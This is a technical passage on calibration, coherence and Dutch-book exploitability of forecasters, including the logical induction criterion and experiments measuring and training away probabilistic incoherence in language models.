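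A predictor can easily defeat such an audit by replacing each bundle with the nearest coherent one, which makes the bound zero. This never increases a bundle's squared error, whatever the outcome, and reduces it whenever the bundle was incoherent. But Kato shows that it can increase the calibration error of the separate answers. The audit can therefore show that a predictor is miscalibrated, but never that it is calibrated.

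### Must a coherent forecaster expect to be calibrated?

Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster is coherent and wrong, but doesn't expect to be wrong. Dawid proved that no coherent forecaster expects to be miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution over all possible weather histories and forecasts each day by conditioning on the weather so far. Someone else selects days for a test, using any rule that depends only on the past and the current forecast. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

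Each selection rule is a test with a stake of 1 on the days it selects and 0 on the others. Given the past, the forecaster considers each of these bets fair, with a variance of at most 1/4. After k bets, the forecaster therefore expects a total profit or loss of the order of √k, or about 1/√k per bet, which tends to zero as k grows. Dawid's proof makes this precise with the convergence theorem for martingales, the mathematical model of a fair game. Dawid's theorem doesn't limit the computation a selection rule can use, so a coherent forecaster expects to pass every test that multicalibration could contain, and many others.

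Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Forecasters often turn out to be miscalibrated, so it seems unreasonable to give miscalibration a probability of zero. A coherent forecaster also can't learn from being miscalibrated. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Lowering the next forecast of 30% to 20% would be sensible. But the forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 30%, so changing the number means having two probabilities for one event on the same information. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat even a coherent distribution as provisional and replace it if it fails badly, although doing so is incoherent.

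Kadane replied that no person could do what the theorem requires. To have such a distribution, the forecaster must anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and decide beforehand how to respond to each. Someone who had done this would have little reason to be surprised later. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a statement about a limit. *The calibration question* similarly allows a subjectivist to blame a bad run on luck, but the subjectivist must weigh this against the chance that the forecaster knew too little. The later standards handle finite records better, since they specify how large an error may be after n cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and defines calibration directly for finite sets of events, requiring the forecasts to add up to the number of events that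 happen.

Dawid had thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent distribution would be calibrated on every possible history. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved in one page that none would be. Suppose that after each forecast x, the probability of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. Then no forecast matches the frequency of rain that follows it. For example, the chance of rain is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%.

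Mark Schervish gave a reason to take such a Nature seriously. He showed that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many histories, and that all computable methods fail together on uncountably many histories. He concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that every computable coherent forecaster gives the whole set of these histories probability zero, so they are negligible in that sense.

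Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, disputes this with a different measure of size, which can be described as a game. Two players take turns adding days to a weather record. On each turn, the second player adds days that go against the forecast, with snow whenever its probability is below 0.5 and none otherwise, until the forecasts are off by at least 1/4 on average on either the low-probability days or the high-probability ones. The second player can always do this, whatever the first player adds, so the forecasts never become calibrated. Topologists call a set of histories negligible if the second player can always keep the record out of it. By that standard, the histories on which a given forecaster is calibrated are negligible, and Belot asks how rationality can require certainty of a success that is so rare. But neither measure of size gives any information about what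 the weather will do, and the topological one also has odd consequences. On a history that is typical in this sense, even the overall frequency of snow never converges.

The adversaries of Oakes and Belot rely on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts, such as 0.499 and 0.5, quite differently. If stakes must vary continuously with the price, the method of Perdomo and Recht passes any finite list of tests on every history, without randomising. If we ignore the descriptions of the cases, a rule that fixes a forecast for every possible past also fixes a probability for every finite history, which is the product of the probabilities its forecasts give to each day's weather in that history. The forecasts are therefore those of a coherent forecaster. So the self-calibrating forecaster that Dawid doubted does exist for continuous tests. It can compute each day's forecast from a running total of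 past errors and a short binary search, without working through every possible future.

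## Coherence against bettors who can combine only a few claims

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability limit the bettor's computing power, and the bettor wins by making a profit on average. Another way to weaken the Dutch-book standard is to limit only how many claims the bettor may combine, while still requiring a sure win. A bettor limited to two claims, for example, would miss the contradiction among the three prices for the rain and the match.

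### Exploitability as a distance

The exploitability of a reasoner's prices is the largest sure profit for a bettor with one share to trade in total,

max over x of min over w of Σᵢ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ),

where the bettor buys xᵢ shares of claim i at price qᵢ and w runs over the possible worlds. As in the rain example, it always equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices. The proof has three steps:

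1. Fix the bets. The profit in the worst world is also the lowest average profit under any probability distribution over worlds, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. So w can run over all coherent prices instead of just the worlds.
2. The bettor now plays a game against an opponent who picks coherent prices. The payoff is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem it doesn't matter who moves first. Let the opponent move first.
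3. The bettor's best reply is to put the whole share on the claim where the opponent's price differs most from qᵢ, which earns exactly that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent prices whose largest difference from q is smallest, and that difference is the distance.

In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a language model predicted a stock's next daily return. It gave probability 0.4000 to a fall of at most one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. The parts add up to only 0.7833. If each claim pays 1 when true, a bettor who buys a third of a claim on each part and sells a third of a claim on the whole makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does. The nearest coherent prices are 0.0111 higher for each part and 0.0111 lower for the whole.

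### Bettors limited to k claims

Dragonevskiy considers bettors who can trade at most k claims at once, and only claims linked by a rule of inference from a given list. For example, negation links two claims and modus ponens links three. The distance theorem applies to each linked set separately, so a k-claim bettor's best profit is the largest local violation, which is the greatest distance between the prices in one set and the coherent prices for that set alone.

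For a fixed k, an algorithm can check this in polynomial time. Among 300 claims there are about 4.5 million sets of three, each with at most eight combinations of true and false, so the calculation is large but feasible. The algorithm also needs as input which of the eight combinations are possible. This could be hard to determine, but the rules of inference settle it for the sets on the list. Raising k never reduces the bettor's profit. Once k equals the number of claims and any set is allowed, that profit equals the full exploitability, and even deciding whether the full exploitability is zero is NP-complete.

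Suppose a reasoner gives a price of 1 to each of the claims "exactly one of A, B is true", "exactly one of B, C is true" and "exactly one of A, C is true". Any two of these claims can be true together (the first two are true if only B is true), so no bettor who trades just two of them can be sure of a profit. But all three can't be true, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C have the same truth value. A bettor who sells one share of each claim therefore collects 3 and pays out at most 2, a sure profit of at least 1/3 per share. The nearest coherent prices are 2/3 for each claim.

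Bettors who can combine more claims can still miss inconsistencies that involve longer chains of claims. Suppose an odd number n of people sit in a circle, and the reasoner is certain that every two neighbours disagree on some yes-or-no question. Any n − 1 of these claims can be true together, but not all n, so only a bettor who combines all of them can win for certain. The profit here is just 1/n per share, but it can be much larger in other cases. There are networks without short loops in which no division of the people into two camps separates much more than half of the linked pairs. If the reasoner is certain that every linked pair disagrees, the claims in any small set can all be true together, but not much more than half of all the claims can. Selling one share of each therefore gives a sure profit of nearly 1/2 per share. So prices that are safe against k-claim bettors can still be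 far from coherent.

### Bets that a sum of squares proves safe

Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, limit which proofs count instead of how many claims a bettor may combine. They consider bets whose payoff is a polynomial in unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature and wind speed. An ideally rational person accepts every bet that can't lose money, and never accepts bets that are certain to lose together. Applying this rule requires deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative, which is NP-hard in general.

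Some polynomial payoffs are easy to recognise as safe because they are sums of squares. The bet that pays 1/4 − x(1 − x) can't lose, because this equals (x − 1/2)². The polynomial 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ is less obviously never negative, but it equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)². An algorithm can look for such a decomposition in polynomial time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require a bounded reasoner to accept a bet if its payoff is a sum of squares, and to avoid sure losses that can be proved in the same way.

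The three-claim example shows how this differs from counting claims. Let a be 1 if A is true and −1 if it is false, and define b and c in the same way. "Exactly one of A, B" then pays (1 − ab)/2. Since a², b² and c² are all 1, the profit from selling all three claims at a price of 1 is

3/4 + (a + b + c)²/4.

Because the square is never negative, this short proof shows that the three shares together earn a profit of at least 3/4. Two-claim bettors find no guaranteed profit. The minimum profit is actually 1, because a + b + c is an odd number and so its square is at least 1.

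This standard also misses some sure losses. The polynomial x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1 never falls below 26/27, but it isn't a sum of squares. Benavoli and colleagues show that a reasoner who meets their standard may value a bet with this payoff at −31. The reasoner may also accept the opposite bet, which is certain to lose at least 26/27. No ordinary probability distribution produces such prices, and writing them as averages over worlds requires giving some worlds negative weights. Benavoli and colleagues attribute these negative probabilities, which are usually a sign of incoherence, to limited computation.

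If the reasoner's initial commitments are coherent, though, the limitation only makes it more cautious. It will never pay more for a further bet than an unlimited reasoner with the same commitments would. Suppose a reasoner is committed to an average of 1 for both x and x². Then x has no variance and must equal 1, so x⁴ is also 1. A reasoner limited to sums of squares of degree four can't derive this and sets no upper limit on the average of x⁴.

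Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, extend the idea to other kinds of proof that can be checked in polynomial time, including one based on linear programming. They show that such a reasoner can hold strange beliefs about ordinary coins, for example that two coins always land the same way up, although no common cause could explain the agreement.

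*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) interprets prices of this kind as the betting odds of an observer with limited computing power. Suppose someone hides a large clique in a random network. The network determines who belongs to the clique, but an observer who can't find it may still give each person a probability of belonging. These odds reflect every inference possible in a restricted proof system, but may miss others that an efficient observer could draw.

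### How exploitable language models are

Andrews and Sarkar computed exact Dutch books against 15 language models. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave each model 60 past returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 related events on the next day. The events distinguish only four ranges of returns, so there are just four possible worlds and full coherence is easy to check. The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 per share for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' squared errors differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

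GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the question contained an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some such remarks raised the bettor's profit about tenfold. Profit also depended on the logical links between the claims. With the number of claims held fixed, sets that included all the parts of some larger event gave profits 0.001 to 0.002 higher than sets that spread the parts over different events. The model could make its prices nearly coherent when it priced all 14 events in a single answer, which almost eliminated the profit.

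Dragonevskiy tested four smaller models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 sets of claims, some about fictional characters and some about real capitals, mountains and rivers. The sets tested negation, paraphrase, conjunction, transitivity and modus ponens. Each question appeared in three formats: a Russian yes-or-no question, an English true-or-false question and a Russian numbered choice. Dragonevskiy planned to end the project if every model's median exploitability, excluding modus ponens, was below 0.05. All four models were below that threshold. Dragonevskiy accepted this result but then looked for cases where the models were still exploitable. The last three columns of the table come from this later search, which excluded the numbered choice because its answers hardly agreed with those from the other two formats.

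| Model | Median, all main patterns | Median, negation in Russian | Median, negation in English | Mean, same claim in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

A bettor can make at most 0.5 per share on a claim and its negation, when the model is certain of both or rejects both. Profits against the smallest model came close to this maximum in Russian. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but the median profit against it was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers.

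Language models may price the same claim differently in two formats because of how they learn. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two equally prolific authors, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. The first writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor can sell at 0.8 and buy at 0.2, for a sure profit of 0.3 per share traded. More data or a larger model won't remove the difference, because the predictions are already perfect.

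Dragonevskiy agrees that the model is right to use style as evidence of who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of format is no evidence about the height of a mountain. The model in this example would pass every test of outcome indistinguishability on the text, where the outcome is what the author asserts. The bettor still profits because both bets depend on whether the claim is true.

### Training against a bettor

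*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposed using measures of this kind to evaluate models and as a penalty in training. Dragonevskiy trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions. Some were also trained with such a penalty, to minimise the profit of a bettor who always made the best two-claim bet, either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats.

In the first experiment, training against the bettor reduced the median profit on negations from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons together. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure, both easy ways to be coherent without being accurate. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, its answers were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

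A second experiment added a calibration term, which penalized the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth for the bettor's claims whose truth was known. The table shows averages over four runs for the version without this term and over ten for the other trained versions.

| Training | Median profit, negation | Mean profit, two formats | Correct on facts | Correct on chains |
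|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, bettor and calibration | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

With all three terms, eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The calibration term may not fully explain this result, because the second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that scored best on a combination of accuracy and coherence. That selection alone could have removed some of the collapsed models.

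Dragonevskiy also tried the calibration term without the bettor. This lowered the profit on negations to 0.118, but the profit across formats was 0.137, no better than with training on facts alone. The calibration term, which tests each answer against the truth, thus left the contradictions between formats in place. The bettor removed many of them but allowed the answers to become uninformative.

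Because of the limit on the number of claims, training against two-claim bettors should improve these models' coherence on new pairs of claims, but not on patterns that take three. In the first experiment, conjunctions fit this prediction but transitivity did not. In the second, the mean profit on transitivity fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, and the result was better than training on facts alone in all ten runs. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit spreads to other claims about the same relation. The results also don't depend on giving the bettor the right pairs. A small neural network that had to find real Dutch books among an equal number of decoys learned to place 75% of its stakes on the real ones, and training against it worked about as well.

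The method was less stable in the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed and got 51% of facts correct. Four more runs with different penalty weights were all stable, but that is too few to tell how reliable the method is at this size.

Dragonevskiy then returned to the original models, measured how far their answers were from 0.5, and found a more basic problem. On a scale where 0 means that every answer is 0.5 and 1 means complete certainty, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every type of claim, including those about fictional characters. Its low exploitability was therefore partly due to overconfidence, because a bettor who uses only logic cannot exploit a model for being certain and wrong. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

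These results fit Kato's examples of predictors that are coherent but miscalibrated, or calibrated but incoherent. Coherence tests and calibration tests each detect faults that the other can miss. Logic alone also can't determine how to correct a contradiction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, but either lowering the second to 40% or raising the first to 50% would remove the contradiction. The paper argues for using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to choose between such corrections. Dragonevskiy found that moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones raised its accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61%, but lowered it on paraphrase pairs from 50% to 47%.

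### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

A system made up of several language models can have the same problem as a reasoner who checks only small sets of claims. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes a system asked to predict which sector would produce the largest IPO of an American AI start-up in 2026. Each of its four models gave a probability for one sector without being told about the other three. A single probability can't be incoherent by itself, but the four added up to 2.50. A bettor could sell one share of each prediction for a total of 2.50 and pay out only 1.

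Kotawala proves that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links claims in different parts. If such a constraint exists, the parts can be given prices that satisfy each part's own constraints but together violate the shared one. One way to prevent this is to have every model answer every question coherently and then average the answers, because an average of coherent prices is coherent. With four models, this takes four times as many answers.

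To measure how often the failure occurs, Kotawala took 469 groups of related questions and randomly assigned each question to one of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B), repeating the assignment four times per group. Kotawala first made each model's answers to the whole group coherent, so any contradiction came from mixing the models. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of cases where exactly one of several outcomes had to occur, 66% of those with a claim and its negation, 43% of those with an "or" and 33% of those with an "and". Replacing the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 left between 22% and 60% of the incoherence.

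Stronger models' contradictions were smaller but no less frequent. On questions where exactly one outcome had to occur, the stronger group, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was incoherent in 98% of cases. Its average straight-line distance from the coherent set was 0.072, compared with 0.118 for the weaker models.

Kotawala tried several remedies on questions of this type. Letting the models search the web slightly increased the average distance, from 0.260 to 0.283. Telling each model about the other outcomes reduced the average to 0.066, but the distance still exceeded 0.05 in about half the cases. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers left 15% of cases above 0.05. A reasoning model that could query the others repeatedly removed all the contradictions, but it needed nearly seven calls per question. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent ones also removed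 all the contradictions, in a millisecond and with no further calls.

The benefit of this correction depends on who uses the probabilities. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a fixed sum among the outcomes in proportion to the system's probabilities. Over 1,770 bets, correcting the probabilities before betting raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, which multiplies the typical payoff by about 1.12. For betting strategies that already remove contradictions, the gain was only 0.006.

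The correction also requires a list of the logical relations between the questions. A system that uses fixed forms for its questions can supply this list. A system whose parts exchange free text must first work out which of their claims are logically related, and Kotawala leaves that problem open.

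## How the tests compare with the logical induction criterion

Making a set of answers coherent requires knowing which logical relations hold between the questions. Nobody has a complete list of these relations in mathematics, because finding new ones is much of what mathematicians do. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the logical induction criterion for a reasoner in this position. The reasoner assigns a price to every sentence of a formal language and revises its prices every day, while a slow theorem prover produces proofs. Bettors may trade at these prices using any efficient strategy. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no such bettor can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

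### The criterion

The reasoner gets its logical facts from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything the process has proved by day n. For example, Dₙ might be the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. On day n the reasoner announces a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence φ. The market is the computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, ….

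A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". This condition is much weaker than full logical consistency. Until the process proves "1 + 1 = 2", a world where that sentence is false remains plausible, because those rules alone do not exclude it. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the process proves more sentences.

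A trading strategy for day n names some sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formula may use every price up to and including those of day n, but the number of shares must change continuously with the prices. If the strategy buys ξᵢ shares of φᵢ, it gains

Σᵢ ξᵢ (W(φᵢ) − Pₙ(φᵢ))

in world W, where W(φᵢ) is 1 if φᵢ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Each term is a stake times the difference between truth and price, the same product as a(x, p(x))·(y − p(x)) in multicalibration. In one of the paper's examples, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05 and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. These trades cost 2.47. In a world with correct arithmetic they gain 0.53 if the conjecture is true and 1.53 if it is false.

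A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the nth strategy in time polynomial in n. A trader's trades from day 1 to day n have a total value in each world that is plausible on day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

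Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process proves the sentence. Before day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 0.5 for each day. From day t on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so by day n the trader has gained 0.5n. Its possible losses never exceed 0.5t and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

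Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 each and ten of ψ at 0.30 each, spending 5 in total. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", at least ten of the twenty shares pay out in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 5.

The condition on losses keeps the standard achievable. Without it, someone who bought a share of an undecided sentence at 0.5 every day would count as exploiting the market, because their gains would be unlimited in worlds where the sentence is true, even though their losses would be unlimited in worlds where it is false.

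### How to construct a logical inductor

The reasoner has to set prices knowing that the traders will respond to them. Garrabrant and colleagues first solve this problem for a single trader. If the trader trades only one sentence, there is a price at which it does nothing, as in defensive forecasting. With many sentences, the demand for each may depend on the prices of all the others, so they use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point in place.

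Here the points of the cube are the possible price lists for the sentences the trader might trade that day. The map adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, any sentence the trader buys must cost 1, and any sentence it sells must cost 0. The trader cannot profit from such trades in any world. An algorithm may be unable to find the fixed point exactly, so it searches lists of rational prices until it finds one where the trades of day n gain at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below 1.

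The next step reduces infinitely many traders to one. The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If no valid strategy appears in that time, it trades nothing for that pair. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader. The algorithm gives each trader a budget b and scales down its trades so that the trader can't lose more than b in any plausible world. A trader whose losses would never have reached b trades as before.

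The pooled trader adds up the trades of every trader k at every whole-number budget b, weighted by 1/2^(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's total is a finite computation. Together, the participants can lose at most 2. Any trader that exploits the market still does so with a large enough budget. The pooled trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 on the others, so it would exploit the market too. But the reasoner sets its prices so that the pooled trader gains less than 1, which means no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

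This plan resembles the online method of pricing against a learning bettor, except that the fixed weights and budgets let it handle an infinite list of strategies.

### What happens to the prices

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making a profit each time and never holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent. If the limit for a theorem were 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 0.1 on each. Similar traders could exploit violations of the other laws of probability, so the limiting prices come from a single probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

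Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve by itself, at least for theorems. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and switch to 1 when it found a proof. Logical inductors also have to recognise patterns before the proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying a share whenever the price was too low and waiting for the proof.

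The day-n prices of the three claims, that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2, have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows, even though the individual prices need not be close to the truth. More generally, the prices satisfy in the limit every linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can generate. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the group's prices approaches 3, even if no efficient method can identify the true sentences.

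For sentences without such a pattern, the prices approach frequencies. A weighting is a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum. An efficient program must be able to write down a formula for each weight, and the weight may depend continuously on the prices so far. A weighting of zeros and ones picks out a subsequence. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p for every weighting. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p.

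"Logical Induction" gives the example of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing these digits is infeasible. If no weighting can pick out positions with more or fewer 7s than usual, the probability assigned on day n to the nth digit being a 7 approaches 0.10 as n grows. The probability for each digit eventually moves to 0 or 1, once a proof settles whether it is a 7.

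### Calibration, with and without feedback

The calibration results concern the same kind of weightings. Take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, and let tᵢ be 1 if the axioms prove φᵢ and 0 if they refute it. The bias up to day n is

Bₙ = Σᵢ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ,

with both sums running from i = 1 to n. The basic theorem is that 0 is a limit point of Bₙ for every weighting. This means that the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. If it converges at all, it converges to 0, but it may not converge.

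Calibration is a special case in which the weight is 1 for prices well inside a range from a to b, 0 for prices outside it, and changes continuously near the ends. If the weights have an infinite sum, the weighted frequency of truth has a limit point between a and b, so if it converges, its limit is also in that range.

The following example shows why the theorem guarantees no more. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on the parity of a different remote digit of π. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 1/2. But each cluster contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so when it ends, the frequency of truth is either at least 0.9 or at most about 0.1. The bias is then at least about 0.4 in one direction or the other. It comes close to 0 only while moving from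 one extreme to the other.

The bias Bₙ does converge to 0 if the reasoner gets feedback in time. It is enough that the weights are zero except on days f(1), f(2), …, and that computing whether φ_f(n) is true takes at most on the order of f(n + 1) steps. Here f must be strictly increasing, with f(n) greater than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n). In the cluster example, one could meet this condition by counting only sentences so far apart that each digit is known before the next one is counted.

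Feedback makes such a difference because a trader needs it to track its wealth and work out how much it can afford to stake. A trader that stakes a small fixed fraction of its current wealth on every bet cannot lose more than it started with. Whenever its average gain per bet rises above some fixed level, even briefly, its wealth has grown exponentially with the number of bets. So a bias that keeps returning, even after long interruptions, would let the trader exploit the market.

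### Point by point

The table compares the criterion with multicalibration and with outcome indistinguishability (OI) when distinguishers see only the case and its prediction.

| | Multicalibration and OI | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner prices | One question per case, for cases from a distribution or a sequence of rounds | Every sentence of a language, every day, forever |
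| What settles the bets | Real outcomes | All worlds that are still plausible |
| What bettors must not achieve | An average profit above ε | Unlimited possible gains with limited possible losses |
| Which bettors count | A chosen class, such as circuits of size s | All polynomial-time traders with continuous stakes |
| When the guarantee applies | After a known number of cases | Eventually, with no stated date |
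| Running time | The predictor is moderately larger than the tests, but finding violations can be slow | Computable, but far too slow to use |
| Claims linked by logic | Covered only if the tests see several answers together | Covered in the long run if an efficient program can list the links |

The difference in subject matter is incidental. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with a process that reveals over time which sentences are true. One market could cover sentences about both the webcam and arithmetic.

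The rule for settling bets matters more. A trader succeeds if its gains are unlimited in some plausible worlds while its losses are limited in all of them. De Finetti's bettor, by contrast, has to win in every world. The worlds that favour the trader may differ from day to day, and none of them has to be the real one, so the trader doesn't need to profit on real outcomes. A reasoner that prices sentences that will never have an outcome needs a rule of this kind. Multicalibration doesn't need one because it considers only cases with known outcomes.

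The two standards also limit profit differently. Multicalibration limits profit per case, so a bettor who earns ε/2 on every case can accumulate unlimited total profit. The logical induction criterion limits the total profit over all time of any trader whose losses are bounded, but that limit can be any finite size and can differ between traders.

### Does either standard imply the other?

The logical induction criterion is older than multicalibration, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss how the two compare. The arguments here follow from the definitions and from Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, and are not taken from the literature.

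A logical inductor can fail multicalibration by the largest possible margin for any finite number of days. Changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor, because a trader can gain or lose only a limited amount on those days. A logical inductor therefore remains one if all its prices for the first million days are changed to 0. If the sentences on those days are all true, its average error over that period is 1.

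The failures can also recur forever. In the cluster example, if the digits are hard enough to predict, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1/2. At the end of every large cluster, its average error over all the sentences so far is about 0.4 or more. It therefore fails the simplest test, which compares the average price with the average outcome, infinitely often for any ε below 0.4. An online multicalibrated forecaster would do much better if it learned each outcome before making the next prediction, because one outcome reveals the whole cluster. It would lose this advantage if it learned outcomes with the same delay as the logical inductor.

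A reasoner can pass every test with an error that shrinks to zero and still fail the logical induction criterion. Suppose it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 1 − 1/n on day n, long after the proof has appeared. The average error over the first n days is about (ln n)/n, which tends to zero. But a trader who buys one share a day gains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n over those days. This total grows without bound, so the trader exploits the market, even though it earns only about 14 in the first million days, an average of 0.000014 a day. If the price were 1 − 1/n² instead, the same trader would never earn more than 1.65.

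A reasoner can be perfectly coherent and still fail the logical induction criterion. For example, a reasoner might always treat the sentences b₁, b₂, … as independent fair coins, in a language with no axioms and no other basic sentences. Its prices are perfectly coherent. On day n, a trader buys one share of "b₁ to bₙ are all true" for 1/2ⁿ, so it spends less than 1 in total. The world where all the sentences are true remains plausible forever, and in that world the trader owns n winning shares after n days. The trader exploits the market because its possible gains are unbounded while its losses stay below 1.

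A logical inductor avoids this loss by keeping the price of such a combination from approaching zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list sentences that are jointly consistent with the axioms, the limiting price of "the first n are all true" stays above some fixed positive number for every n. This applies, for instance, to the infinitely many axioms of standard set theory, if they are consistent. The criterion is stricter than coherence in this respect, because it also requires the reasoner to assign a positive limiting probability to every sentence on such a list being true together.

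The standards agree in one important case, when each sentence's truth value is easy to compute before the next prediction. The feedback theorem then implies that a logical inductor's error tends to zero at every range of prices within every group that an efficient program can recognise. This includes a group containing only the sentences of days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which make up a vanishing share of the total. The usual multicalibration error would give almost no weight to so small a group.

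The logical induction criterion does not require the errors in different groups to shrink at the same speed, and no common deadline for all of them could exist. A program can have any finite list of days written into it, so on any date, some efficiently recognisable group consists exactly of the sentences so far whose prices were too low. Multicalibration can have a common deadline because it fixes the class of groups and its complexity in advance.

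### Sentences about their own price

In a sufficiently expressive language, Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence χₙ that is true exactly if the reasoner's price for it on day n is below 1/2. A bettor who bought a share of χₙ when its price was below 1/2 and sold one otherwise would earn at least 1/2 every day, whatever prices the reasoner set, because the sentence is true in the first case and false in the second.

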